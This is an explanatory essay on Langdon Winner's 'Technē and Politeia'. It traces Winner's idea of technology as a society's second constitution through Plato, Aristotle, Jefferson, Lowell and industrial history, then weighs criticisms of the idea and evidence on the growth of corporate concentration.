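# Langdon Winner's "Technē and Politeia": technology as a society's second constitution

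## What is the essay, and what does it take from Plato and Aristotle?

"Technē and Politeia" is an essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner about how technology governs the people who live with it. In Greek, *technē* means an art or craft, the skilled knowledge of how to make or do something, and Winner also uses it for technology in general. *Politeia*, which is also the Greek title of Plato's *Republic*, means the constitution of a city: the order of its offices and of its citizens' way of life. Winner argues that the factories, power grids, transport lines and communication networks of an industrial society form a second constitution, which nobody wrote and hardly anyone debated, but which determines who has authority over whom and on what terms people belong.

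Winner studied political theory at Berkeley during the student protests of the 1960s and early 1970s. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he thanks the theorists Sheldon Wolin and John Schaar among his teachers there, and recalls that lectures on Thucydides, Aristotle or Hobbes always seemed to bear on the dilemmas of the moment. He went on to teach at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and to preside over the Society for Philosophy and Technology (Deléage, *Le philosophe, la baleine et le réacteur*).

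The essay first appeared, with the subtitle "The Technical Constitution of Society", in the collection *Philosophy and Technology* (Durbin and Rapp, eds., 1983). The editors put it in a part headed "Can Technological Development be Regulated?", right after a critique of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society to fit. It then became the third chapter of Winner's book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), where it closes the part on a political philosophy of technology.

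"Technē and Politeia" is much less famous than the chapter before it, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". But in his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (2020) wrote that it now seemed "fairly obvious" that material things sometimes reflect political conditions. He placed at the centre of the book the suggestion that "material artifacts can be seen as constitutional phenomena", blends of technē and politeia that together express the quality of life in a society.

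The Greek sense of "constitution" is wider than the document a modern reader is likely to have in mind. In Book 4 of the *Politics* (Harris Rackham's 1944 translation), Aristotle writes that "a constitution is a certain mode of life of a state." Earlier in that book, he remarks that a city's laws may set up an undemocratic constitution while its customs and social system make it run democratically, and that the opposite happens too. This happens mostly after a change of regime, when people keep their old ways for a time. A city's constitution in practice can therefore differ from the one in its laws. Winner does not cite the remark, but it gives good ancient support to his claim that technical systems form a constitution "de facto", alongside the official one.

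### What Winner had argued before

Much of the thesis was in place by 1977. Near the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner separates two ways of treating technology as a political problem. The more familiar approach is to estimate risks and costs, look for safeguards, and argue over who should bear the burden. On this view, technology requires legislation. Winner's own view is that technology "in a true sense is legislation", because technical forms do so much to fix the pattern and content of what people do. He also already uses the later essay's key word, describing new technologies as "institutional structures within an evolving constitution". Most of that constitution, he thinks, takes shape piece by piece without public scrutiny. He compares his contemporaries to an imaginary set of American founders who slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787 without saying a word. He prefers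 to call this condition somnambulism rather than determinism. Sleepwalkers can wake up, and in the same pages he holds out the prospect of deliberately matching technical systems to political ideas.

How much room there is for that depends on the technology. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, distinguishes two cases. The political effects of a flexible technology vary with the design or arrangement people choose, so understanding them requires asking who chose it. An inherently political technology requires, or strongly favours, one pattern of power however people design it, so the important decision is whether to adopt it.

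In the 1986 reprint, Winner argues that the social results of renewable power will depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people build around it, although some advocates believed the technology was intrinsically democratic. He places nuclear power among the inherently political technologies. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, someone would have to guard it against theft, which could lead to security checks, covert surveillance and wiretapping for ordinary citizens as well as workers in the industry. He allows that a single system may have both flexible and intractable parts. His distinction still applies to technologies more or less one at a time, whereas "Technē and Politeia" is about what they amount to together.

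### Plato's shipwright

Winner begins the essay with Plato's analogy between statecraft and other crafts. In the *Republic*, the *Laws* and the *Statesman*, ruling a city is a technē with its own knowledge and skills, like architecture, weaving or shipbuilding. Plato used the analogy against democracy, since it implies that amateurs should not run public affairs. Winner is more interested in its implication that statecraft, like other crafts, has a product. That product is a good constitution, which is well made and ought to last.

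Winner's favorite image comes from the seventh book of the *Laws*, Plato's dialogue about a second-best city. Plato's speaker observes that a shipwright starts by laying down the keel, which marks out the shape of the whole vessel. The speaker is doing the same for human lives, and asks "by what means or manner of life" people will best make their voyage over the sea of time. The passage suits Winner well because the speaker is designing a way of living more than a set of offices. Later in the essay, Winner reuses the image, saying that the keels that matter now are transit systems, energy supply, information networks and household instruments.

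Plato's *Laws* also bars craftsmen from citizenship and citizens from the crafts. Winner correctly reports the reason, that each occupation demands a person's full attention. He also takes the rule as a sign that Plato was "deeply suspicious" of the material arts, and holds that moral and political philosophers have shared this discomfort ever since. The stated reason does not fully support that reading. In Book 8, Plato argues that citizens already have a craft, maintaining the city's public order, which takes long practice and much study, and that hardly anyone can do two crafts well. He is arguing for specialisation, and he even counts citizenship as a technē. Aristotle is more openly disdainful. He forbids the citizens of his best city to live as mechanics or traders because such a life is "ignoble and inimical to virtue".

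Winner adds that Plato tried to put his craft into practice by going to Syracuse to make its tyrant a philosopher-king, but Winner names the wrong tyrant, Dionysius the Elder. According to the autobiographical Seventh Letter, whose authenticity scholars dispute, Plato first visited Syracuse during the Elder's reign and befriended the tyrant's brother-in-law, Dion. He attempted political reform there some twenty years later, after the Elder had died and Dion had persuaded the new ruler, Dionysius the Younger, to send for him. The attempt failed, as Winner says, and the mistake doesn't weaken his argument.

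The direction of the comparison matters to Winner's argument. In Plato, he writes, technē is a model for politics "and not the other way around". He finds the same one-way comparison in Rousseau, who likened the lawgiver to an engineer inventing a machine, and in the metaphors of the American founders. His central historical claim is that "it did not occur to anyone" that the analogy might one day hold in reverse, that technē might itself become politeia and technical forms of life might shape society in their own right. When that happened, he says, political theory was totally unprepared.

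### What Aristotle adds

Winner mentions Aristotle only once in the 1986 chapter, in passing, as someone who joined Plato in asking what the best form of political society is. Aristotle deserved more, because the craft analogy is as much his as Plato's. In the seventh book of the *Politics*, he compares the lawgiver to a weaver or a shipwright, who can do good work only with good material. The lawgiver's material is a population and a territory. Aristotle also describes Hippodamus of Miletus, who designed both cities and a constitution. Hippodamus invented the division of cities into blocks and laid out the streets of Piraeus, the port of Athens. By Aristotle's account, he was also the first person outside politics to attempt a description of the best constitution.

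Aristotle finds a fault in the analogy while criticising Hippodamus, who had proposed that the city honour anyone who discovered something to its advantage. Aristotle worries that this would encourage people to propose repealing laws, or the whole constitution, as a public benefit. So he asks whether a city should change its ancestral laws when better ones are available, and first sets out the case for doing so. Medicine and gymnastic training improved by departing from inherited practice, and statesmanship, as an art like them, should improve in the same way. He adds that some old laws are absurd, such as one at Cyme that let a prosecutor prove a murder charge by producing a certain number of his own relatives as witnesses.

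Aristotle accepts that some laws should sometimes change, but he rejects the parallel between law and craft, because a craftsman who adopts a new method is doing "a different thing from altering a law". People obey laws only through force of custom, which takes a long time to grow. Changing laws lightly therefore weakens law itself, a harm that a physician does not cause by adopting a better remedy. Where the improvement is small, a city does better to put up with the mistake.

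This is a serious objection to Plato, because a better law, unlike a better keel on a ship, may do harm until people get used to it. It is a much weaker objection to Winner, and in one respect it supports him. If technical systems have come to work as laws do, people will have built habits around a road network or a power grid over generations, just as Aristotle supposed they did around a statute. Anyone who replaces such a system then risks the harm Aristotle saw in legal reform, as well as having to pay for new equipment. The likeness is limited, though, because equipment such as a locked gate can compel people who have had no time to get used to it, which Aristotle thought a new law could not do.

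### Did it really occur to nobody?

Winner's sweeping claim that nobody foresaw the reversal can be tested against the *Politics*. In the first book, Aristotle calls a slave a living tool, which masters need because lifeless tools cannot do their work unaided. If a shuttle could weave and a quill could play the harp on its own, he says, craftsmen could do without assistants and masters could do without slaves. For Aristotle, slavery is one of the three relations that make up a complete household, and households make up the city. Such a change in equipment would therefore remove a whole form of authority.

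Aristotle uses the self-working tools to explain why slavery exists, not to make a prediction. He likens them to the legendary statues of Daedalus and the moving tripods of Hephaestus. A few lines later he weakens the example by calling the shuttle an instrument of production and the slave an instrument of action, someone who helps the master to live and not to make things. Winner quotes the passage in *Autonomous Technology* to show that the slave and the machine were virtually equivalent in Greek thought, then turns to the modern hope that automation will free people from toil. He had therefore already read an ancient author who linked tools to rule, if only in a fable, when he wrote that the reversal had occurred to no one.

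The military chapters are better evidence that technē shapes politeia. In the sixth book Aristotle matches types of armed force to types of regime. Country suited to horses favours a powerful oligarchy, because the inhabitants depend on cavalry for their safety and only the owners of large estates can keep studs. Ground fit for heavy infantry favours the next form of oligarchy, since that service is for the well-to-do. Light infantry and naval forces are "an entirely democratic element". Aristotle gives the premise in the seventh book: those who have the power of arms can decide whether a constitution stands or falls. The price of equipment determines which class does the fighting, and that class can then insist on a share in government. Terrain accounts for some of the effect, but technē seems to account for some of it too.

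Aristotle advises oligarchs who fear the light infantry of the poor to train their own sons in the same exercises. He also says a city can have a fleet without giving its oarsmen citizenship. The marines, who are free men and belong to the infantry, control the crew, and villagers and farm workers can serve as sailors. Heraclea, a city of moderate size, manned a large fleet of triremes this way. In Winner's vocabulary, Aristotle is treating the warship as a flexible technology. Warships tend to promote democracy, but a city that does not want democracy can crew them with non-citizens.

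Aristotle's advice on fortifications is even closer to "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". He says a citadel on a hill suits oligarchy and monarchy, level ground suits democracy, and an aristocracy should have several strong positions. But he starts from the regime and asks which defences fit it; he does not say that a citadel will turn a democracy into an oligarchy. The passage is therefore weak evidence that he foresaw the reversal, but rather strong evidence that he anticipated Winner's practical question of which forms of technology are compatible with the kind of society people want to build.

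By 2020 Winner had quietly softened the claim himself. In the new preface, he writes that historians "from antiquity to the present day" have pointed out the political significance of material objects. His example is Thucydides' account, in his history of the war with Sparta, of the stone walls that protected Athens and joined it to Piraeus. On Winner's reading, the Spartans wanted the walls gone because they threatened to shift the balance of power and signalled that Athens was prepared to act alone.

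Winner confuses two building projects here. The Spartan protest in Thucydides' first book concerns the wall around Athens itself, which the Athenians were rebuilding after the Persian retreat, some twenty years before they began the Long Walls to the sea. A balance of power between cities is also not a constitution. Another passage in Thucydides would have supported Winner's point better. Thucydides reports that while the Long Walls were going up, some Athenians were secretly in touch with a Spartan army, hoping it would end both the democracy and the building. Those men, at least, seem to have thought that the walls and the democracy were connected.

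The Greek cases are nearly all about war, and Aristotle gives a reason to expect this. In the seventh book he argues that a city needs property but that property is not part of it. Farmers, craftsmen and labourers are "a necessary appurtenance" of the city, whose parts are the class that fights and the class that deliberates. Ships and citadels bear on the constitution because they affect who among these parts can hold power. On this scheme, looms and ploughs have no bearing on the constitution, even though everyone depends on them. Winner's claim is therefore wrong about technology in general but much closer to right about production, which Aristotle left outside the constitution and the industrial revolution later transformed.

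## How, according to Winner, did industry become a second constitution?

Winner argues that production began to reshape the constitution just when political thinkers were most confident that they could design one. He begins the modern part of this history with Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In "The Legislator", a chapter of the *Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau calls the lawgiver "the engineer who invents the machine" and the prince only the mechanic who sets it up and makes it go. Rousseau hoped to do the lawgiver's work himself, and wrote treatises on the constitutions of Corsica and Poland.

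Rousseau writes that whoever gives a people its institutions must feel able to change human nature, and he quotes Montesquieu's remark that rulers first establish institutions "and afterwards the institutions mould the rulers". He also says that the person who drafts the laws has no right to enact them, because only a free vote of the people can do that. Winner quotes neither passage, but both bear on what he later says about industrial systems, which also mould the people who live with them and which nobody put to a vote.

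The leaders of the American Revolution got the chance that Rousseau had wanted. Winner illustrates their thinking with Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist 9*, one of a series of newspaper essays of 1787–88 urging Americans to ratify the proposed Constitution. Hamilton concedes that the small republics of Greece and Italy swung between tyranny and anarchy. If nobody could have devised "models of a more perfect structure", he says, the friends of liberty would have had to give up republican government as indefensible. But the "science of politics", like most other sciences, had improved, and now offered separate departments of government, legislative checks and balances, judges who keep their posts during good behaviour, and elected representatives. Hamilton adds his own proposal to enlarge the "orbit" in which a republic revolves, either by making the state larger or by uniting several states.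 Winner takes this language of orbits and balances as a sign that the *Federalist* writers saw the founding as the creation of "an ingenious political/mechanical device".

### Jefferson's warning and the mills at Lowell

While statesmen were reviving the craft of constitution-making, the industrial revolution was producing its own ways of arranging people, machines and materials. Winner writes that these "very soon began to compete with strictly political institutions" for power, authority and loyalty. He finds an early warning in Thomas Jefferson's *Notes on the State of Virginia*, which he dates to 1781.

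European economists held that every state should try to manufacture for itself. In *Query XIX & Query XX* of the *Notes*, Jefferson answers that Europe had to find work for people who had no land, whereas America had land to spare. He adds a moral reason, that a farmer lives by his own soil and effort while a manufacturer depends on the "casualties and caprice of customers". Such dependence "begets subservience and venality" and makes people "fit tools for the designs of ambition". He roughly measures a state's corruption by the proportion of its other citizens to its farmers. He exempts the carpenters, masons and smiths whom farming needs, but would leave the other workshops in Europe. Americans would pay to ship goods across the Atlantic, but he expects them to make up the loss in "happiness and permanence of government".

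The end of the passage matters most to Winner's argument. Jefferson writes that a people's manners and spirit keep a republic vigorous, and that their decay is "a canker which soon eats to the heart of its laws and constitution". A way of making things could therefore ruin a constitution by degrading the people's manners and spirit, even if the text stayed the same.

Winner says that Jefferson gave this advice "in this book at least", and by 1816 Jefferson had changed his mind. In a letter, *To Benjamin Austin* (January 9, 1816), he explains that Britain and France had shut American trade out of the ocean and the country had lost a thousand ships. Americans, he wrote, had to "place the manufacturer by the side of the agriculturist". He still based his argument on independence, but in the *Notes* he had meant the citizen's independence from customers, and now he meant the nation's independence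 from foreign suppliers. He expected the old question to return if anyone proposed to manufacture more than the country needed for itself.

The warning in the *Notes* rested on a belief, which Winner traces to Greek and Roman writers, that wealth corrupts the frugality and self-restraint on which a free society depends. In 1775 a speaker before the Continental Congress called on citizens to "banish the syren LUXURY" from their borders. Anyone who held this belief had reason to be very cautious about technical innovation and economic growth. Winner sees signs, such as the factory town of Lowell, Massachusetts, that some Americans still wanted to fit industry to republican ideals well into the 1830s.

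The men who brought the factory system to New England had a practical motive for such an attempt. Many Americans feared that manufacturing would bring the same evils to America that it had brought to Europe. According to Charles Sanford's *The Intellectual Origins and New-Worldliness of American Industry*, the textile manufacturers had to reassure the public about moral standards to win its support and to find workers in a country where labour was expensive.

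At Lowell, where the first mill opened in 1823, the companies recruited young women from farms and villages and lodged most of them in company boardinghouses. According to the National Park Service's *The Mill Girls of Lowell*, boardinghouse keepers enforced curfews and strict codes of conduct. The companies expected workers to observe the Sabbath and encouraged them to avoid drink. Most worked twelve to fourteen hours a day, with a half day on Saturday, and a factory bell called them to and from the mill. Many gained some economic independence and a livelier social life than their villages had offered.

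The women also used republican language, but against the companies. In early protests they called themselves "the daughters of freemen", whose rights nobody could trample with impunity. They struck twice in the 1830s and campaigned for a ten-hour day in the 1840s. They failed to get it into law, but the companies cut the working day to eleven hours. Winner gives Lowell only a few lines, and concludes that such efforts were neither prominent in the economy nor successful in their own right. He says that from the 1840s, the idea that republican virtues might shape or limit industry dropped out of common discussion. It survived in the laments of writers such as Henry David Thoreau and Lewis Mumford, whom people now dismiss as romantics.

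### From virtue to abundance

Winner explains this change partly by arguing that republican thinkers had accepted the capitalist pursuit of wealth decades before the first mill opened at Lowell. Citing Albert Hirschman's *The Passions and the Interests*, he recalls that thinkers from Machiavelli to Montesquieu and Adam Smith had reversed the ancient view of wealth. They argued that a passion for glory often leads to conflict, whereas people who pursue their economic interest tend to behave rationally, which makes government stable. Most of the framers of the Constitution agreed. They expected Americans to use whatever instruments they needed to get rich, and they expected competition between these interests to keep any one faction from gathering too much power.

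By the middle of the nineteenth century Americans had added a second idea, that abundance and freedom are the same thing. As Winner reconstructs their reasoning, the country was rich in land and resources, and its people had escaped the fixed ranks of older societies. Everyone could pursue their own economic goals, but only if there was enough to go round. With a large surplus, inequalities would hardly matter, and America would avoid the class conflict that had plagued ancient democracies. New machines enlarged the surplus, so Americans greeted factories, railroads and telegraphs as democratic freedom itself. One writer of the 1850s praised them for making life's comforts "accessible to the many instead of the few".

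Alan Trachtenberg notes in *The Incorporation of America* that many Americans before the Civil War thought industrial technology and the factory system would serve republican values. Jefferson had asked what manufacturing would do to the republic, but the believers in abundance thought they already knew. Winner adds the later example of Franklin D. Roosevelt, who is supposed to have said that if he could put one American book into the hands of every Russian, it would be the Sears, Roebuck catalogue.

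If technology liberates people by producing plenty, its form matters little. Winner writes that someone holding a cornucopia does not "worry about its shape". He quotes the historian Karl Polanyi, who described the same change of attitude in industrial Britain. According to Polanyi, traditional statesmanship held that a community should, if possible, slow undirected change that was too fast, but educated people in the nineteenth century forgot this and showed a "mystical readiness to accept the social consequences of economic improvement". In 1896 a writer in *Scientific American* dismissed the speculative philosophy of the past as "a too empty consolation". Winner finds the same neglect on the left, since Marxists as well as liberals looked for freedom in material plenty and welcomed whatever technology seemed to produce it fastest.

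Once people believed that industrial growth would bring about the good society by itself, the only urgent questions left were about how well the machinery ran. Winner traces the American interest in efficiency to Benjamin Franklin's maxims about saving time, effort and money. By the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, efficiency had become something of an obsession among the well educated, who applied it to personal and social life as well as to machines. Progressive Era reformers wanted trained professionals to run government efficiently and so free it from corrupt party machines and selfish interest groups.

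Winner thinks efficiency appealed to them because it promised democratic results without the trouble of democratic politics. Showing that a policy was efficient made it seem scientific, agreed upon and morally urgent. But efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and it depends on what someone chooses to count as each. He says Americans did not worry much about that choice as long as they were getting more for less.

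### The technical constitution and its five features

Winner argues that the systems of manufacturing, communication and transport built over the past two centuries have grown together and now form "de facto a constitution of sorts". This technical constitution is, for Winner, the lasting order of power, authority and membership that a society's technical systems create in practice. It consists of sociotechnical systems, meaning equipment together with the people, roles and rules needed to run it. A railway in this sense includes its timetable and its managers.

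Later in the chapter Winner calls each area of technical organisation a "regime of instrumentality", a form of rule that people live under. Broadcast television and the automobile are each such a regime, and energy has several, including coal, petroleum and nuclear power. A full description of these regimes and their connections would describe the "second constitution", which exists alongside the political constitution and sometimes overlaps it. Its members need not belong to the same country. In the book's preface, Winner writes that although the map shows no country called Technopolis, "in many ways we are already its citizens".

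In Winner's account, this order grew "invention by invention, industry by industry" without following a political theory, and he does not suggest that anyone planned it. Its character is therefore easier to see in hindsight than it was at the time. He lists five features and says there are many others. He also grants that factors other than technology strongly influenced all these developments, but does not say which.

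Fast transport and communication allow people in one place to direct events in many others. Large corporations, government bureaucracies and the military have used this ability to centralise control to an extraordinary degree, and Winner thinks little has effectively checked them. Each step seemed expedient and rational, and dependence on highly centralised organisations gradually became a dominant social form without anyone explicitly choosing it. Winner later mentions electronic funds transfer, which was new when he wrote. Colleagues of his who studied it concluded that it could shift power from smaller banks to large national and international ones.

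New devices and techniques tend to raise the size at which an organisation works best, so over the past century more and more people have come to live and work in institutions that earlier generations would have called gigantic. Defenders of these institutions point to economies of scale, since a large plant can often produce each unit more cheaply than a small one. Winner accepts that these savings can be impressive, but he adds that great size always reflects the power that very large organisations acquire, whether or not the savings exist.

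Industry relies on hierarchical authority to run complicated systems in what seems the most productive way. Managers divide the work into roles governed by rules, and people give and take orders along a chain of command. Winner's main example is the workplace, which he calls "undisguisedly authoritarian". Professionals higher up have more freedom, which they justify by their scientific and technical expertise. In the preceding chapter, he quotes Friedrich Engels on the cotton mill, where workers had to keep regular hours because the steam engine set the timing of the work.

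Hierarchies based on religion and tradition were starting to weaken when industry arrived, and the need to build and maintain technical systems provided a new reason for hierarchy. "It was a godsend for inequality," Winner writes. Americans had long reassured themselves that what happened inside a company had little to do with public life. Winner doubts that the two are so easily separated, and cites a study of business leaders who wondered whether "one man, one vote" could work for a nation when it did not work for a firm.

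Large, centralised and hierarchical systems tend to crowd out other ways of doing the same thing. Industrial techniques eclipsed craftwork, agribusiness made small-scale farming "all but impossible", and high-speed transport displaced slower ways of travelling. Winner is less concerned with the lost tools, which a museum can preserve, than with the lives people led with them.

Winner argues that large technical organisations often manipulate the consumer needs, markets and political institutions that are supposed to keep them in check. In his example, advertisers use sophisticated psychology to make people want what the existing system can supply. They sell political candidates the same way they sell deodorant and Coca-Cola, "with similar results". Winner considers American regulation modest on the whole, and he argues that industries have often asked for the rules that govern them or captured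 those rules later. When the government outlawed a monopoly, a few enormous firms with just as much influence sometimes took its place.

### Questions answered without debate

Winner thinks that a society answers some of the oldest questions in political philosophy as it adopts one technical system after another. He lists five: whether power should be centralised or dispersed, how large the units of social organisation should be, what justifies authority, whether a free society depends on uniformity or diversity, and how a public should deliberate and decide.

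The questions follow the same order as the features, though Winner does not say so. Industrial systems have centralised power, enlarged organisations, and based authority on expertise and the needs of production. They have favoured uniformity by driving out the alternatives. They have affected public deliberation by letting large organisations help form the wishes and rules that are supposed to direct those organisations. Winner says that for a century or more people have answered these questions in the language of efficiency and productivity, and have built the answers into arrangements that seem only to provide goods and services.

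According to Winner, the framers of 1787 knew they faced the same kind of questions. They studied and debated each feature of the government before deliberately choosing it. They also understood that their rules would shape the nation's life for a long time, so they accepted a special responsibility, one of "wise political craftsmanship". Winner takes two centuries of relatively stable government as a sign that they did the job well.

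Winner says the technical constitution has founders too. They include the inventor Thomas Edison, the car maker Henry Ford, and financiers and managers such as J. P. Morgan, John D. Rockefeller and Alfred P. Sloan of General Motors. Others were less famous but built just as much. Theodore Vail made the Bell telephone system into a national network, Samuel Insull did much to create the large electric utility, and William Mulholland brought water to Los Angeles from the distant Owens Valley.

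Winner says that many of these men fought fierce political battles to get what they wanted, and he calls Mulholland's campaign for the Owens Valley water a classic case of ruthless manoeuvring. But he thinks they lacked political wisdom. They cared about profit, control of their organisations and "the pleasures of innovation", and seldom about how their work would affect the structure of society or its justice. The belief in freedom through abundance also gave them little reason to consider these effects, because on that view every technology liberates people, whatever its size or shape.

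This neglect was more serious because the system builders made their decisions early, when they could still have arranged things differently. In the preceding chapter, Winner compares technical innovations to "legislative acts or political foundings" because people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a system. After that, equipment, investment and habit make the early choices practically impossible to change.

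## Is "constitution" the right word, and does the evidence show centralisation?

A lawyer could object that Winner has misused the word "constitution". In modern English it usually means a set of basic rules that an assembly adopted and that judges can use to strike down laws. Technologies such as the telephone network and the railways were not adopted as rules of government, and courts do not strike down laws for conflicting with how they operate.

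Winner can rely on the Greek sense of "constitution", which never depended on enactment. He can also point to unwritten constitutions such as Britain's. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey divided the British constitution into laws, which courts enforce, and conventions, which they do not. By convention the monarch assents to every bill that Parliament passes. No judge would order the monarch to do so, but a description of British government that omitted this convention would be badly wrong. A political arrangement can therefore be constitutional without a founding document or enforcement by courts.

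The comparison with constitutional conventions is limited, because a convention lasts only while officials believe they ought to follow it. Commuters who drive because their town has no trains do not think they have a duty to drive. Critics can call an official's breach of convention unconstitutional, but they cannot say the same of a family that disconnects its house from the grid. The technical constitution distributes power without supplying a standard for judging how people use it, so Winner has to take that standard from political theory.

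The official constitution can also overrule the technical one. In 1982 the American government settled an antitrust case against AT&T, the owner of the national telephone network that Winner credits to Theodore Vail. At the start of 1984, the year after Winner's essay first appeared, AT&T gave up its local telephone businesses to seven regional companies. Later events fit Winner's argument better, since mergers had brought all seven under three companies by the end of 2006.

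Later writers about the internet have kept the word "constitution". Sirota's *What Is the Constitution of Cyberspace Like?* treats cyberspace as a normative order, and Dhruv Deepak and Ben Manski write of technology's "constitutional capacities" in the P2P Foundation's *Technology and Code as Constitution*. A reader of Winner's chapter at The New Atlantis found its core arguments "rather elusive" and thought that Winner, in avoiding simplistic answers, gave no clear ones. The complaint is fair about the word "constitution", which Winner uses both for a way of life and for a set of answers to questions about power, a narrower use that is easier to test.

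### The comparison with 1787

Winner contrasts the framers, who debated what they were building, with industrialists who did not. But the framers also debated slavery and chose to protect it. Their Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, barred Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808, and required the return of people who had escaped. It left voting rights to the states, most of which limited them largely to white men with property or taxable wealth. The delegates also met behind closed doors, and most people living in the United States had as little say in the design of the new government as they would later have in the design of the railways.

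This weakens Winner's praise of the framers' "wise political craftsmanship" more than it weakens his argument. His argument requires only that the framers recognised political questions as political, and their bargaining over slavery shows that they did. That bargaining also shows that deliberation does not guarantee justice, so an open debate about technology could still produce an unjust system if the wrong people held it. Besides complaining that nobody deliberated, Winner needs to say who should take part.

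The history of slavery also offers a good example for Winner's argument, though he does not use it. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, made short-staple cotton profitable across the South and helped entrench slavery there. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Under the three-fifths rule, that growth added to the slave states' seats in Congress. The gin was one of several causes, but it helped change how the Constitution distributed power while the wording of the rule stayed the same.

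### Is Winner a determinist?

In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey lists Winner's *Autonomous Technology* among the works that presuppose a determinist view, and cites historians and sociologists who think such views fail empirically. Brey's reading is understandable, because in a passage from the book quoted in *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner replaces the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" and then asks whether technical conditions predominate "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power".

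"Technē and Politeia" does not present technology as developing by its own logic. Its system builders fight for what they want, and Winner blames them for neglecting the consequences, which would make little sense if they had no choice. He is also more cautious than his critics allow about how far technology shapes society. The five features, as quoted in the blog essay *Winner's techne and politeia, 22 years later* (2010), are mostly tendencies. Transport and communication "facilitate" control from a centre, and new devices have "a tendency" to increase the most effective size of organisations. In the 1980 essay, too, Winner writes that some technologies require a certain social order, but he specifies that he means practical, not logical, necessity.

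These qualifications answer the charge, but they make the theory harder to test. Because Winner does not name the other factors, he could attribute any small, democratic and successful enterprise to them. A fair test, which Winner's essay does not include, would compare places that adopted the same equipment under different laws or owners.

### The dispute with the constructivists

Soon after the essay appeared, a group of sociologists and historians began to explain a technology's form by the social groups who contended over it. This approach, social constructivism, left little room for any determinism. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who set out the best-known version in the 1980s, argued that an artefact has "interpretive flexibility", meaning that different groups see different problems in it and even disagree about whether it works. Its form settles once the groups agree that the problems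 are solved, a stage Pinch and Bijker called closure.

Bijker's study of fluorescent lighting is an example of the method. Lamp makers could offer a tube that gave the same light for much less power, but electric utilities feared they would sell less electricity. The two industries settled on a high-intensity lamp, which used the new efficiency to give more light, though the physics of the tube did not require that choice.

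Winner attacked constructivism in a 1991 address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology, which he published in a journal in 1993 as "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He wrote that constructivists had opened the "black box" of technical design, but that the box they revealed was "still a remarkably hollow one". Brey summarises his case as four criticisms. Constructivists study how a technology arises and neglect what it does to people. They follow the groups that took part in shaping it and overlook the groups that were kept out and the struggles that set the agenda. They miss deeper cultural and economic causes. They also decline to judge the technologies they study.

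The fluorescent lamp helps illustrate Winner's worry. Two powerful industries reached a settlement that suited them both, and a historian can explain how they did so without asking whether it was good for anyone else.

Eduard Aibar, a philosopher who had worked with Bijker, replied in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* (1996). He argued that the constructivists' relativism is a rule of method and does not imply that all technologies are equally acceptable. The rule forbids historians to explain a machine's success by saying that it worked better, because people's agreement that it works is part of what needs explaining. Aibar also denied that critics need a privileged moral standpoint. Weaker groups, he wrote, usually know their own interests quite well but lack the resources to act on them. He granted that closure is seldom a democratic agreement and that his colleagues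 had so far paid too little attention to politics.

The disagreement that matters most for "Technē and Politeia" is about timing. Winner thinks that early choices soon harden, whereas Aibar thinks no moment is special for democratic control, because people can always reopen a black box if they do enough work. But Bijker himself, in a passage that Brey quotes, accepts that an artefact can become "obdurate" once groups have invested heavily in it, and that one may then say, naively, that it "determines" social development. Given that concession, the two sides differ mainly over how much work reopening takes. It may be modest for a lamp, but it is enormous for a continental power grid, the kind of system the essay is about.

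Brey thinks most of Winner's criticisms concern the narrow scope of constructivist research, not its method. He reports that by the later 1990s constructivists had begun to study excluded groups and social consequences, perhaps partly in response to Winner. Bijker had hoped that showing people that things could have turned out differently would help the less powerful, but Brey found no convincing evidence that it did. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later article on the approach's neglect of social structure, repeats Winner's objection about power, that the approach implicitly treats all groups as equal and assumes everyone relevant is present when designers make their choices.

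Winner's approach and the constructivist one are more compatible than the dispute between them suggests. Constructivist case studies can be read as records of how people drafted particular clauses of the technical constitution. They show bargaining where Winner's essay mostly shows drift, which gives him a better answer to the charge of determinism than his own cautious wording does. However, they do not explain what the clauses amount to together.

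### A century of larger firms

Two of the five features, the growth of central control and of organisational size, should be visible in economic statistics, but Winner offers no figures for either. The best long series for American business is in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024), which uses digitised reports published by the US Internal Revenue Service since 1918. The reports group corporations into size brackets and give the number of firms in each bracket and their total assets, sales or income. Because the reports do not identify individual firms, the economists estimated the share of the largest ones by fitting a statistical curve to each bracket. Other methods gave almost the same results.

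Concentration rose on all three measures. The longest continuous series, for assets, starts in 1931:

| Share of all corporate assets | Early 1930s | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 percent of corporations | 70% | 97% |
| Largest 0.1 percent of corporations | 47% | 88% |

Measuring the top 1 percent of firms can mislead, because when many tiny companies enter, the top 1 percent includes more firms even if the largest have not changed. Kwon and colleagues therefore also looked at fixed numbers of firms. In manufacturing, the hundred largest held around 20 percent of assets in 1909 and over 50 percent by the 1970s. Concentration rose more strongly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that.

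Winner was therefore right that large organisations had long been becoming more dominant, and the trend continued for decades after he wrote. But the figures cover only assets and sales, which is narrower than his claim. They do not show how many people work in large organisations or how closely head offices control them, since a firm can own a great deal and leave most decisions to local managers. The series also begins after J. P. Morgan and John D. Rockefeller had built most of their businesses, so it misses much of the period that Winner treats as the founding.

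The figures also don't measure power over customers. Kwon and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about market power, and they note that when large firms enter one another's markets, concentration can fall in a particular town or product while rising nationally. Shoppers may have more stores to choose from even as fewer owners control the country's stores. This weakens Winner's case less than it would weaken an economist's case about prices, because Winner is interested in the owners.

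The hardest question is whether technology caused the rise in concentration. Economists have proposed several explanations, including economies of scale from new technology, weak antitrust policy, changes in the population and low interest rates. In a working-paper version of their study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) reported that concentration rose most closely alongside industries' investment in research and information technology. That is a correlation, and it no longer appears in the abstract of the published article. The difference in timing between industries also suggests a link, since computers spread through shops and offices in the same decades that those businesses became more concentrated. However, merger policy also became more permissive in those decades.

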